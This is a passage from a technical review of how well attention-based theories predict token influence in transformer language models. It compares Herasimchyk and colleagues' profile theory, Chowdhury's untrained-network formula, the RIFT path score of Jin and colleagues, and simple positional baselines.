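A rule that predicts high influence at both ends of the text might do much better than recency. As an idealised case, suppose influence falls linearly from the first token to a low point, then rises linearly to the same height at the last token. If the low point is a fraction a of the way through a long text, recency has a Spearman correlation of 1 − 2a with this profile. A correlation of 0.57 for bloom-176b would put its low point about a fifth of the way through, and 0.43 for mpt-7b would put its low point a little over a quarter of the way through.

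On these idealised profiles, a rule given the low point would score 1. A rule that ranked tokens by their distance from the nearer end, which puts the low point in the middle, would score only 0.59 and 0.74. The theory scores higher than either rule that needs no fitting. A rule with one fitted number might still beat the theory, but fitting it requires measured influence, which the theory does not need.

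Whether including content improves the theory also depends on which of the two measures of agreement is used. For bloom-176b, adding measured content lowers the Spearman correlation from 0.91 to 0.83 but brings the predicted curve much closer to the measured one. For mpt-7b, it lowers the correlation from 0.88 to 0.53 and hardly changes the distance between the curves.

One possible reason that bloom-176b's correlation falls while its distance improves is that many positions in the middle of a text have almost the same influence, so tiny errors can change their order while barely changing how influence is distributed. Randomly shuffling the least influential 55% of positions would reduce a perfect correlation to about 0.83. If the aim is to predict how much influence each part of a text has, the improvement in distance matters more than the fall in correlation.

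### Distances in the later version

The later version covers ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, five with ALiBi and five with RoPE. Its texts come from FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), DCLM-Baseline (general web text) and Wikipedia. Over the 30 combinations of model and text collection, the theory's mean Wasserstein distance from gradient influence is 0.09, compared with 0.62 for attention-only rollout and 0.60 for rollout with w fixed at 0.5. The theory has the smallest distance in all 30 combinations.

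This advantage doesn't depend on measuring influence with gradients, because the gradient and blank-out profiles are only 0.06 apart on average. On FineWeb-Edu, the theory's mean distance from the gradient profiles is 0.10. Wasserstein distances obey the triangle inequality, so the theory's mean distance from the blank-out profiles is at most about 0.16, while that of rollout with w = 0.5 is at least about 0.54.

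### What simple profiles would score

The distances for attention-only rollout can also be used to estimate how a flat profile would do. If a prediction puts all the influence on the first token, its distance from the measured profile is how far the mass has to move on average. This equals the mean position of the measured influence, on a scale where the first token is 0 and the last is 1. Attention-only rollout is close to this extreme, so its distance of 0.66 for falcon-rw-7b puts the mean position of the measured influence at about 0.66.

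A flat profile has a mean position of 0.5. The distance between two profiles, measured as the work needed to turn one into the other, is at least the difference between their mean positions, so the flat profile is at least about 0.16 from the measured one for falcon-rw-7b.

The same reasoning applies to a recency rule. The power law from the gradient study of Pythia and Qwen2.5-0.5B, with an exponent of 0.85 and no constant floor, has a mean position of about 0.79 in a text of 256 tokens. The first two columns of distances below are the published results for FineWeb-Edu, and the last two are the estimated minimums:

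| Model | Attention-only rollout | Theory | Flat profile, at least | Power-law recency, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| falcon-rw-7b | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| mpt-7b | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| mpt-30b | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| bloom-7b1 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| bloom-176b | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| qwen2.5-7b | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| qwen2.5-32b | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
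| qwen2.5-72b | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| qwen3-8b-base | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| smollm3-3b-base | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The minimums are approximate because attention-only rollout may not have collapsed completely onto the first token. It probably came close, because in five of the models it has the same distance to two decimals as rollout with w = 0.5, as we would expect if both had almost collapsed. If some predicted mass remains on later tokens, the true mean position is probably a little higher than the table implies. That would raise the minimum for the flat profile and lower the one for power-law recency.

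The theory clearly matches better than the flat profile for falcon-rw-7b, mpt-30b and bloom-176b. For qwen2.5-7b, the gap of 0.01 is too small to mean much. For qwen3-8b-base, the theory's distance is 0.09 and the flat profile's is at least 0.08, so either could be closer. The flat profile's distance could be much larger than 0.08, because a profile with tall peaks at both ends can have a mean position near 0.5 and still be far from flat.

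The distance between a flat profile and the measured influence also has an upper limit, which is about μ² − μ + ½ when the measured influence has mean position μ. For these ten models, the limit is between 0.26 and 0.28, so a flat profile is certain to be closer to the measured influence than either of the rollouts with which Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their theory. Even a rule that puts all the influence on the last token would be closer than the rollouts, at distances of 0.34 to 0.42.

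They describe the fall from about 0.6 to 0.09 as a reduction of roughly 85%. Averaged over the ten models in the table, a flat profile would differ from the measured one by 0.12 to 0.26, so it would achieve at least two thirds, and possibly almost all, of the theory's improvement over attention-only rollout. Most of the reduction comes from the theory no longer assigning nearly all influence to the first token.

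The theory does better against power-law recency, which has a higher minimum distance in all ten models, although the margin is only about 0.02 for mpt-7b. A plain decay from the output can't describe influence in these models because it is spread too widely over the text. A decay with a constant floor is a stronger alternative. If the floor made up about 58% of the total influence, the mean position would fall to 0.62, the average for these models. We can't tell from mean positions alone how well the rest of that curve would fit.

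The choice between gradients and blank-out could also change the result, because the theory and the flat profile's minimum differ by only 0.01 or 0.02 in several models. All these estimates are for texts of 256 tokens. Herasimchyk and colleagues also tested texts of 2,048 tokens, and the simple rules would need new estimates for those.

### The choice of mixing formula

The theory has no parameter fitted to the influence profiles, but its accuracy depends heavily on the formula for w. With the simpler formula from the first version, Herasimchyk and colleagues found distances of 0.29, 0.38 and 0.48 for the three Qwen2.5 models, 0.24 for Qwen3 and 0.42 for SmolLM3. A flat profile could be at most about 0.27 away in any of these models, so it would have been closer than the theory in four of the five RoPE models.

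The newer formula reduces those distances to between 0.09 and 0.12. Among the ALiBi models, it greatly improves the fit for falcon-rw-7b and mpt-30b but worsens it for mpt-7b and both BLOOM models, with the distance for bloom-7b1 rising from 0.04 to 0.13.

The newer formula accounts for updates that cancel part of the residual state, which is a good argument for it that has nothing to do with influence. But Herasimchyk and colleagues also defend it by its better average fit to the measured profiles, so the same ten models no longer provide a fully independent test. Results from models not used to choose the formula would be more convincing.

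### Borrowing a profile from another model

Another simple rule is to measure one model's profile and use it to predict the others. This could be a strong baseline because the measured mean positions in the table range only from about 0.58 to 0.66, so one model's profile would usually have nearly the right balance between early and late tokens for another.

The theory's average distance of 0.10 is larger than this whole range. The theory might still predict correctly which models give late tokens more influence, since its errors may lie mostly in the details of the curve rather than in the mean position, but the distances don't show that it does. One could test this by comparing predicted and measured mean positions across models, or by checking whether each model's measured profile is closer to its own prediction than to the predictions for other models.

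A borrowed profile would also reproduce any pattern that comes from the texts. Herasimchyk and colleagues cut off each text after a fixed number of tokens, so the first position always holds the beginning of a text, while the last can fall anywhere in it. If openings are unusually informative, perhaps because they contain titles, part of the measured influence of early tokens comes from their content. In the theory for ALiBi models, that influence comes entirely from the architecture.

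### Chowdhury's formula for untrained networks

The formula given earlier for even attention leaves out the residual connections. Chowdhury also derives a version that includes them, with the same w in each of the H layers. The last token then receives a separate spike of (1 − w)ᴴ, and the rest of the influence follows a smooth curve whose density at a fraction x of the way through the text is

Σᵣ C(H, r) wʳ (1 − w)ᴴ⁻ʳ (ln(1/x))ʳ⁻¹ / (r − 1)!

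with the sum running from r = 1 to H. Here r is the number of layers in which information passes through attention, rather than staying in the residual connection. The factors before the logarithm give the share of influence with that number of attention steps, and the remaining factors give the profile of an attention-only network with r layers.

The profile is flat for r = 1 and falls throughout the text for every larger r. With two or more layers, the whole curve therefore falls steadily from the first token to the next-to-last. For three tokens, two layers and w = 0.5, the exact predictions are 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44.

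The Spearman correlation of 0.99 for the untrained Qwen2-0.5B covers 2,048 positions. Influence was measured as the gradient of the sum of all output scores, not of one word's probability.

The formula predicts the same order for all tokens before the last one at any depth of at least two layers and any w above 0. The rule "earliest first, last token on top" therefore has essentially the same correlation as the formula. The values of w and H can affect where the last token ranks, but moving one token among 2,048 changes the correlation by at most 0.003. The correlation of 0.99 confirms that influence in the untrained network falls with position almost everywhere, but it is not evidence for the formula's particular curve, because any other falling curve would score the same.

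The Wasserstein distance of 0.02 says more, since it depends on the sizes of the predictions. Each step of even attention halves the mean position, so the formula's mean position is (1 − w/2)ᴴ. For the 24 layers of Qwen2-0.5B, this gives:

| Attention share w | Mean position of predicted influence |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 |

These four predictions rank the tokens almost identically, but at most one of the first three could be within 0.02 of the measured profile, so getting that close requires a suitable value of w.

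Chowdhury calls w "the fitted parameter" but gives no value for it. If Chowdhury chose w to match the measured profile, the small distance shows that one curve in the family fits well. That is informative, because adjusting one parameter can't produce every curve shape, but it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. The theory allows such a prediction because it links w to the strength of the random value and output matrices, which anyone can calculate before measuring influence.

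The value of w also determines how hard it was to reach 0.02. If w was about 0.3 or higher, nearly all the predicted influence was close to the start, and a rule that assigned all the influence to the first token would do almost as well. If w was close to 0.05, the influence was spread over the whole text and no such rule would work.

### After training

Chowdhury also compared the untrained network with a pretrained Qwen2-0.5B, but reports no correlation or distance between the formula and the pretrained profile. The comparison is based on the valley between the two ends of each curve. The ratio of highest to lowest influence rises from about 100 before training to about 1,000 after, which Chowdhury takes as evidence that ordinary training does not remove the valley.

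A smaller experiment followed a new network through its first 100 training steps, with ten texts held out for measurement. Sharp local peaks appeared within about 50 steps, and the valley deepened relative to the last token. This supports the claim that the valley survives early training, though 100 steps on 50 documents is a tiny fraction of normal pretraining.

Training changes the end of the profile more. The recency effect is a spike on the last token alone before training, but it covers the final 10% to 15% of the text in the pretrained model. The formula cannot produce this wider peak or the spikes at document boundaries, because it spreads attention evenly and places the residual spike on a single token.

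The correlations in the first version of Herasimchyk and colleagues' paper suggest that Chowdhury's formula would order tokens poorly in trained models. The formula ranks the last token highest and the rest from earliest to latest. Attention-only rollout presumably ranks all tokens from earliest to latest, and moving the last token to the top can raise the correlation by at most 0.02 in a text of 256 tokens. If rollout does rank tokens this way, the formula's order would score no more than about −0.55 for bloom-176b and −0.41 for mpt-7b, which is worse than a random order, whereas its fit before training is nearly perfect. Chowdhury tested a different model, but the contrast suggests that a good fit at initialisation is not enough to explain the profile of a trained network.

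### The profile as the target

Chowdhury calls Herasimchyk and colleagues' claim to have found an architectural effect "partially circular", because they measure w in trained models. Training affects w, so the criticism is fair if the claim is that architecture alone determines the profile. It applies less to their predictions, because they calculate w without using measured influence.

In the later version, Herasimchyk and colleagues answer that Chowdhury's model is a special case of theirs, with even attention and a constant w. They point out that this special case gives a falling curve with a spike at the end, rather than the broad U-shape they find in trained models. Duerinckx, Geshkovski and Rossi (2026), in *Kinetic Theory for Transformers and the Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomenon*, prove that a U-shape also arises under certain conditions in a toy decoder with an ALiBi-like penalty. The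 size and position of the two peaks are therefore better evidence for a particular theory than the general shape.

One could also object that the theory doesn't predict which words matter, but Herasimchyk and colleagues state that their target is a pretrained model's systematic influence profile across a corpus. Their prediction should therefore be compared with other profiles, such as a flat one or one borrowed from another model. Even a perfect average profile would explain little of the within-prompt rankings of Jin and colleagues, where measured influence hardly depends on position.

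## Do the predictions still hold when tokens are ranked within one prompt?

The predictions of attention rollout and attention flow mostly do not hold when tokens are ranked within one prompt. Jin and colleagues tested both on nine sets of prompts, and neither reached a mean correlation above 0.37 with measured influence in any set. Their method, RIFT, follows only the best single path from a token to the output and reached mean correlations of 0.52 to 0.68. Position explains very little of RIFT's agreement with measured influence, because influence hardly depended on position in most of their prompts. But on their synthetic prompts, marking the relevant words gave a higher correlation than RIFT.

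### Scoring a token by its best path

RIFT is the electrical score introduced earlier that uses only the route with the lowest total resistance. Each connection has a resistance of 1/c, where c is its entry in the rollout matrix with w = 0.5. The score of a token at position s is therefore

RIFT(s) = 1 / (minimum over routes of Σ 1/c)

where the sum runs over the connections of one route from s to the output position, one per layer.

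The earlier example with three tokens and two layers shows how this works. Token 1 has three routes to position 3:

- staying at position 1 and then jumping to position 3 has a resistance of 1/1.0 + 1/0.1 = 11.0;
- going through position 2 has a resistance of 1/0.3 + 1/0.3 = 6.7;
- jumping to position 3 and staying there has a resistance of 1/0.1 + 1/0.6 = 11.7.

The lowest resistance is 6.7, so token 1 scores 1/6.7 = 0.15. The table compares RIFT with rollout and with three simpler scores that also appear in the experiment:

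| Score | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout: sum over all routes | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| RIFT: lowest resistance of one route | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Multiplicative path: largest product along one route | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Widest path: best route judged by its weakest connection | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Largest attention weight from the output position | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

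Rollout ranks token 2 first because it adds that token's two routes together. RIFT counts only the stronger one, so having many weak routes does not raise early tokens' scores.

Adding resistances also penalises a weak connection heavily. For token 1, the route through position 2 has a slightly smaller product than staying and then jumping (0.09 against 0.10), but RIFT ranks the route through position 2 higher because neither of its connections is as weak as 0.1.

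The calculation works backwards from the last layer and keeps the lowest resistance found from each position, so one sweep scores every token. It took 0.9 to 3.4 milliseconds per prompt on a single processor thread. Replacing each token of a Wikipedia prompt in turn took a graphics card 4.4 seconds for one model and 11.4 seconds for another.

### How the experiment worked

Jin and colleagues used three Qwen3 models, two with 1.7 billion parameters and one with 4 billion, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Most of their prompts are synthetic. They contain short records such as "river: M" along with background prose, and the answer is always a single letter. There are three tasks:

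- In single-hop lookup, the prompt asks for the letter that belongs to one key.
- In two-hop lookup, the key leads to another word, which leads to the letter, and a second chain of records competes with the right one.
- In first-value recall, each key appears twice with different letters, and the model must give the earlier one.

The other 128 prompts come from SQuAD, a standard collection of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Jin and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly and whose one-word answer occurs once in the paragraph.

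They scored 12 tokens in each prompt. In the synthetic prompts, these were the words of the relevant records, up to six words from other records, and some background words. In the Wikipedia prompts, they were the answer, some words that also occur in the question, and words drawn at random from the paragraph. Measured influence is the average effect of two random replacements.

They first expected effective conductance, which lets current spread over all routes, to predict influence. It failed on 384 exploratory prompts, where the best single path did far better. Because a method chosen after seeing those results could have done well by chance, they tested RIFT on 576 new prompts in nine sets of 64. Before measuring influence in these prompts, they decided that RIFT would pass only if it beat token distance, rollout and flow in every set, with a 95% confidence interval for each difference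 entirely above zero.

### Results on the new prompts

RIFT won all 27 comparisons:

| Model and prompts | Agreement of two replacements | RIFT | Lead over distance | Lead over rollout | Lead over flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B base, mixed layout | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-1.7B instruct, mixed layout | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-4B instruct, mixed layout | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
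| Qwen3-1.7B base, interleaved | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B instruct, interleaved | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3B, mixed layout | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3B, interleaved | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-1.7B instruct, Wikipedia | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3B, Wikipedia | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

Background prose separates the records in the interleaved layout. In the mixed layout, it separates them only in single-hop prompts. In all other mixed prompts, it forms one block before the records.

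The leads range from 0.23 to 0.88, and the lowest confidence bound is 0.16. But the largest lead overstates how much RIFT adds to position. Early words mattered slightly more in that set, so closeness to the output scored about −0.19. A rule favouring early words would have scored about +0.19 and reduced the lead to 0.49. Even if we choose the better direction for each set after seeing the results, RIFT leads by at least 0.41.

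Jin and colleagues also compared RIFT with the measurement noise. RIFT's predictions correlate with the effect of a single replacement at 0.48 to 0.63, which is 77% to 96% of the correlation between two replacements. These percentages overstate how close RIFT is to perfect, because the second replacement is as noisy as the first, and a perfect theory should predict the first better than the second does. By the square-root rule for reliability, the best attainable correlation with one replacement is about 0.77 to 0.84. RIFT reaches roughly 61% to 77% of that, so a better theory could improve on it considerably.

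### Why distance scores near zero

The results by task show when position is useful:

| | Single-hop | Two-hop | First-value | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 283 | 34 | 131 | 128 |
| Distance | −0.11 | 0.50 | 0.04 | −0.15 |
| Rollout | 0.23 | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Flow | 0.08 | −0.50 | −0.04 | 0.14 |
| RIFT | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Agreement of two replacements | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

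Distance predicts measured influence well only on the two-hop prompts, where the relevant records are next to the question. RIFT's lead over distance falls to 0.18 on those prompts. In the other tasks, the relevant words can be almost anywhere, so position gives little indication of which tokens matter. Jin and colleagues don't report how strongly RIFT correlates with distance in the two-hop prompts. If that correlation were 0.5, RIFT's partial correlation with measured influence, controlling for distance, would still be about 0.57.

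The design is a good way to test whether RIFT depends on position. In the exploratory prompts for the 1.7B base model, RIFT correlated with measured influence at 0.59 and with closeness at 0.19, while closeness correlated with measured influence at 0.13. Putting these averages into the partial-correlation formula gives 0.58, so position accounts for almost none of the correlation between RIFT and measured influence. This is approximate, since the formula should be applied to each prompt separately.

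Because of the same design, the experiment can't measure how much recency explains in ordinary text. When a model continues a story or an article, the words that matter are often nearby. The 12 scored tokens also exclude the question, which lies between the records and the output in the synthetic prompts. The influence curve is steepest over those last few tokens, so the test omits the part of the prompt where distance should predict influence best. Distance might predict influence much better in a test that scored every token of ordinary prose.

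### Marking the relevant words

Jin and colleagues also tried a shortcut other than position, an indicator that scores words in the relevant records 1 and everything else 0. On the synthetic prompts it reaches 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's 0.52 to 0.63. In single-hop lookup, anyone could compute this indicator without access to the model by finding the record whose key appears in the question.

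The indicator's scores were close to the highest possible. If a record contributes two scored words, such as "river" and "M", the indicator marks two of 12 tokens, and its Spearman correlation can be at most 0.65. For two-hop prompts, it marks four, and the maximum is 0.82. Averaging these maximums, weighted by the number of prompts of each kind, gives 0.65 to 0.70 across the sets, the same as the observed range. The relevant words must therefore have had the largest effects in nearly every prompt, and a method that could identify them would score well even if it captured nothing else about influence.

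RIFT does identify the relevant words. It ranks a randomly chosen relevant word above a randomly chosen irrelevant one 95% to 99% of the time, compared with 58% to 73% for rollout. Among the remaining words of the synthetic prompts, its correlation with measured influence is only 0.19 to 0.33. These words have small, noisy effects, and the effects measured with two different replacements correlate at only 0.29 to 0.43. Even so, a perfect theory could reach a correlation of about 0.67 to 0.78 with the average of the two measurements.

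Scoring only 12 tokens therefore has a large effect on the headline correlation. Two relevant words make up a sixth of the scored tokens but less than 2% of a prompt with 130 to 260 tokens. If Jin and colleagues had scored every token, the indicator's correlation could not have exceeded about 0.15 to 0.21, and RIFT's would have depended mostly on how it ranked all the other words. RIFT's correlation of 0.52 to 0.63 on synthetic prompts shows that it can pick out the relevant words from a small selection, which is useful, but probably overstates how well it would rank a whole prompt.

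The Wikipedia results are stronger evidence that RIFT captures more than relevance. The indicator for this dataset marks the answer and the nearby words that also occur in the question. RIFT scores 0.68 for Qwen3 and 0.67 for Llama, compared with 0.61 and 0.60 for the indicator, though Jin and colleagues give no confidence interval for the difference. Among the words the indicator doesn't mark, RIFT still correlates with measured influence at 0.44 for Qwen3 and 0.42 for Llama, a little over half of the attainable 0.78. Word frequency might explain some of this correlation, but they did not test it as a baseline.

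RIFT also ranks the answer word first among the 12 in 55 of 64 Wikipedia prompts for Qwen3 and 60 of 64 for Llama. Distance, rollout and flow do so in at most 13.

### How much the path itself contributes

In 94% to 100% of prompts, RIFT's best route for the token that holds the answer moves between positions only once. It stays at the token's own position for some layers, moves to the output position, and stays there. Each layer spent in place adds between 1 and 2 units of resistance, whereas a move with attention weight a adds 2/a, which is 10 units for a weight of 0.2 and 200 for a weight of 0.01. The score therefore depends mainly on how strongly the output position attends to the token in one layer.

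Jin and colleagues also compared RIFT with the largest attention weight and found that RIFT leads by 0.03 to 0.20, with a confidence interval above zero in eight of the nine sets. Subtracting these leads from RIFT's scores gives 0.38 to 0.60 for the largest attention weight, well above rollout. Averaged over the sets, RIFT leads rollout by 0.36 and the largest attention weight by 0.11. The largest attention weight therefore achieves about 70% of RIFT's improvement over rollout without searching for a path.

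Other ways of scoring one route also come close to RIFT. The widest path ties in four sets and trails by 0.04 to 0.06 in the others. The multiplicative path ties in two and trails by up to 0.10 in the rest. Jin and colleagues added these comparisons after the main test, so the rule they fixed in advance does not cover them. The evidence that one strong connection predicts influence better than a sum over all routes is much firmer than the evidence for adding resistances in particular.

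### Gradients and other limits

RIFT's advantage is less consistent when gradients measure influence. On the seven synthetic sets, Jin and colleagues recorded the sensitivity of the final state to each token and the gradient norm of the gap between the right and wrong answers. RIFT leads on six sets for final-state sensitivity and on five for the gradient norm. Rollout matches or beats RIFT for the instruction-tuned 1.7B and 4B models in the mixed layout.

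Replacement is a better test than gradients for finding which words an answer depended on, because gradients measure only the effect of tiny changes. But a theory that predicts gradients well, as in Herasimchyk and colleagues' fit to average profiles, won't necessarily predict replacement effects well, or the reverse. The distinction also matters for gradient-based attribution, because the gradient multiplied by the embedding correlates with replacement effects at only 0.18 to 0.33 on the synthetic sets.

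The study is also small by current standards. No prompt has more than 307 tokens, no model has more than 4 billion parameters, and the four models come from only two families. Every answer is a single token, and the study measures influence only on the last position. A longer context would contain many more irrelevant words that might by chance receive a large attention weight in some layer, so RIFT could become less accurate even if the model still used the right facts.

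### Other recent tests

Four other recent papers test attention-based scores by masking, hiding or patching tokens. None compares these scores with a rule based only on position, so we can't tell how much of their reported success such a rule would match.

Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, also look only at attention from the output position. For each token, they take the largest weight any head gives it in each layer and multiply these weights across layers. A small constant keeps one low weight from bringing the whole score close to zero. On 350 SQuAD questions with Llama 3.1-8B, they measured how well each method ranked the answer words above the rest of the passage, where 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.601, compared with 0.147 for rollout and 0.113 for random scores.

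They also masked up to 20% of the passage and compared the damage from masking the words each method ranked most important with the damage from masking those it ranked least important. On the version of this test that compares the generated texts, their method scored 0.315 and rollout 0.082. AttnLRP, a more compute-intensive form of layer-wise relevance propagation, scored 0.323.

Rollout located answers only slightly better than the random baseline, but that baseline does not measure how well a preference for early or late words would do. The direction of that preference could also differ from Jin and colleagues' experiment, since here the passage comes after the question and its last words are closest to the output. The answer-ranking scores are somewhat inflated for every method because Lan and colleagues scored each method at the step of the generated response where it ranked the answer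 best.

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) estimate a token's influence by adding up the attention that each head gives it, multiplied by a learned weight for that head. They learn the weights by hiding 32 random sets of tokens in each of 2,000 training examples. Their method, AT2, predicted the effects of hiding tokens better than average attention or gradient norms did, and about as well as methods that need dozens of new runs for every example. They tested it on summaries and questions with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and on the written reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

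A positional baseline would be especially informative for AT2. Some heads may attend mostly to recent tokens whatever the words are, and if recent tokens matter more in the training examples, AT2 can learn to give those heads a large weight. Scores that contain no information about individual tokens can also do well on the main test, which hides each token with probability one half and correlates the probability of the model's original response with the summed scores of the remaining tokens. If 5 of 100 tokens contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, giving all 100 the same score yields a correlation of about √(5/100) = 0.22, because hiding fewer tokens tends to leave more of the important ones. A positional rule would have a similar advantage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also measured how far the response's log-probability fell when they hid the five highest-scoring tokens, which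 avoids this problem.

HETA, the method of Pramanik and colleagues, does use attention propagation. It multiplies a version of rollout by a combination of two other measurements: the curvature of the model's output with respect to a token, and the change in the predicted probabilities when that token is masked. They compared its ranking with the effects of patching, which replaces a token's contribution inside the network with one from a reference run. The Spearman correlations were as follows:

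| Method | GPT-J 6B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| HETA | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| HETA without the rollout factor | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Rollout alone | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Gradients | 0.41 | 0.40 |

HETA's score already includes the measured effect of masking each token, so its 0.78 does not show how well attention alone predicts influence. The rollout factor appears to raise the correlation by about 0.25 in both models. But rollout often follows position, so a factor based only on position might provide some of the same improvement. Rollout alone scores much higher here than in Jin and colleagues' nine sets, where it reaches 0.03 to 0.37. They attribute those low scores to relevant records that can appear anywhere in the context.

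Position also affects another of HETA's tests. In each prompt, Pramanik and colleagues put an irrelevant story passage first, then a science passage that contains the answer, then the question. They scored each method by the weight it gave to the relevant words minus the weight it gave to the story. A rule that put all its weight on the last word of the science passage would score at least zero, while rollout, integrated gradients and three other methods scored below zero. The weights in each example sum to 1, so no method could score above 1 by the published definition. HETA's reported scores of 4.25 to 5.10 must therefore be on some other scale.

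In *PR-XAI*, Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht (2026) apply PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, to a network of attention weights and their gradients. They masked the highest-ranked tokens in five text-classification datasets and averaged the fall in the predicted probability over different amounts of masking. On short film reviews, the average fall was 0.412 for their best version, 0.372 for a version using attention without gradients, and 0.322 for rollout. Gradients therefore account for part of the improvement over rollout.

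They ran one experiment that partly controls for position. They added neutral sentences before and after film reviews and checked whether the most important tokens stayed the same. With 100 to 200 tokens of padding, 71% of the tokens in their method's top tenth stayed there, compared with 61% for raw attention. A method that simply favoured one end of the text should do badly on this test, because the padding moves the review away from both ends.

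These results come from classifiers without a causal mask and may not carry over to decoders. Azarkhalili and colleagues expect their method to give too much importance to late tokens in a decoder, because PageRank follows a random walk and the mask would let the walk move only forward. Rollout gives too much importance to early tokens, because it traces the paths backwards from the output.

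## Why does a high rank correlation not show that a theory has found the mechanism?

RIFT ranks the tokens of a retrieval prompt far better than position does, but its correlation of 0.52 to 0.68 with measured influence doesn't show that a transformer sends information along a path of least resistance. A rank correlation tests only the order a theory predicts, and different mechanisms can produce the same order. A high correlation therefore favours a theory only over rivals that predict a different order.

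Suppose a theory predicts that influence rises with each token in a six-token prompt, and the measurements show the same order. If every order were equally likely, the chance of this result would be 1 in 720, so it is strong evidence against the hypothesis that the order is random. But another theory might predict the same rise for a different reason. The result is no evidence against that theory, even if it is repeated on thousands of prompts.

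### Three mechanisms with one ranking

Take a prompt with three phrases, introduced by "first", "then" and "finally", and treat each phrase as one token. Three invented two-layer models read this prompt, and in each of them rollout describes the flow of information exactly:

- **Attention decay.** A distance penalty divides the attention weight by four for every phrase further back. The attention share w is 0.5.
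- **Residual retention.** There is no distance penalty. The attention weights are those of the earlier three-token example, in which the last position gives itself a weight of only 0.2. But w is 0.1, so the residual connections carry most of each state past the layers unchanged.
- **Learned habit.** The model has learned that the last phrase usually matters most, and it recognises that phrase by the word "finally". It has no distance penalty, but the three introductory words happen to give it the same attention weights as the model with attention decay. Again, w is 0.5.

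The table shows the influence of the three phrases, in order, before and after two changes to each model:

| Model | Unchanged | No distance penalty | No residual connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention decay | 0.05, 0.17, 0.78 | 0.32, 0.24, 0.44 | 0.12, 0.30, 0.58 |
| Residual retention | 0.04, 0.11, 0.85 | 0.04, 0.11, 0.85 | 0.60, 0.36, 0.04 |
| Learned habit | 0.05, 0.17, 0.78 | 0.05, 0.17, 0.78 | 0.12, 0.30, 0.58 |

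All three unchanged models rank the phrases from latest to earliest, so any theory that predicts recency has a Spearman correlation of 1 with each of them. Comparing the sizes of the influences hardly helps, because the Wasserstein distance between the profiles for attention decay and residual retention is 0.04, no more than the typical gap between gradients and blank-out in real models. Attention decay and the learned habit produce identical attention matrices, so rollout gives the same result for both.

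The changes distinguish the three models. Removing the distance penalty breaks the recency ranking only in the model with attention decay, and removing the residual connections reverses it only in the model with residual retention. If the ranking survives both changes, the learned habit is the remaining candidate. Swapping the words "first" and "finally" tests for that habit directly. The profile of the model with the habit becomes 0.62, 0.11, 0.27, so the opening phrase now matters most. The other two models' profiles stay the same if their attention ignores these words.

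A real model may combine all three mechanisms, and their contributions do not just add up. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) measures influence by the squared size of the gradient and divides it into contributions from residual connections, attention and processing at each position. The squared total also depends on how these contributions line up. If two of them have sizes 3 and 4, the total is 49 when they point the same way, 25 when they are at right angles and 1 when they point in opposite directions. Huan and Yuan prove that certain conditions are enough to produce a U-shaped profile, but neither the causal mask nor the residual connections produce one in every case. A measured U-shape is therefore weak evidence about how much each contributed.

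### Predicting the effect of a change

A stronger test is to predict how token influence will change when someone alters the model. A fixed positional rule can't predict any change, because the tokens keep their positions and so get the same scores.

Herasimchyk and colleagues ran a test of this kind on three ALiBi models and three RoPE models. They multiplied the output of attention in every layer by β, which was either 0.8 or 1.2, and left the residual connections alone. To make their predictions, they recalculated the attention share from the sizes they had recorded in the unchanged model:

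w(β) = (s + βa − r) / (2s)

As before, r and a are the sizes of the residual state and the attention update, but s is now the size of their sum after the update is multiplied by β. In the earlier example, with r = 4, a = 3 and the two vectors at right angles, w falls from 0.40 to 0.33 when β = 0.8 and rises to 0.46 when β = 1.2. The new shares went into rollout with the original attention matrices. Weaker attention should then move influence towards the end of the text, and stronger attention towards the start.

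They checked the predictions on 1,024 prompts per model, using the share of influence on the first 26 and last 26 positions. Six models, two values of β and two ends of the text gave 24 predicted changes. All 24 measured changes were in the predicted direction, although four of the 95% confidence intervals included zero.

The predictions of size were much less accurate. For bloom-7b1 at β = 0.8, the theory predicted that the share of the first 26 positions would fall by 1.21 percentage points, and it fell by 0.74. The gap was wider at the end of the text. These are the changes in the share of the last 26 positions at β = 0.8, in percentage points:

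| Model | Predicted | Measured | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| bloom-7b1 | +8.44 | +2.31 | 1.99 to 2.62 |
| mpt-7b | +8.92 | +1.61 | 0.46 to 2.81 |
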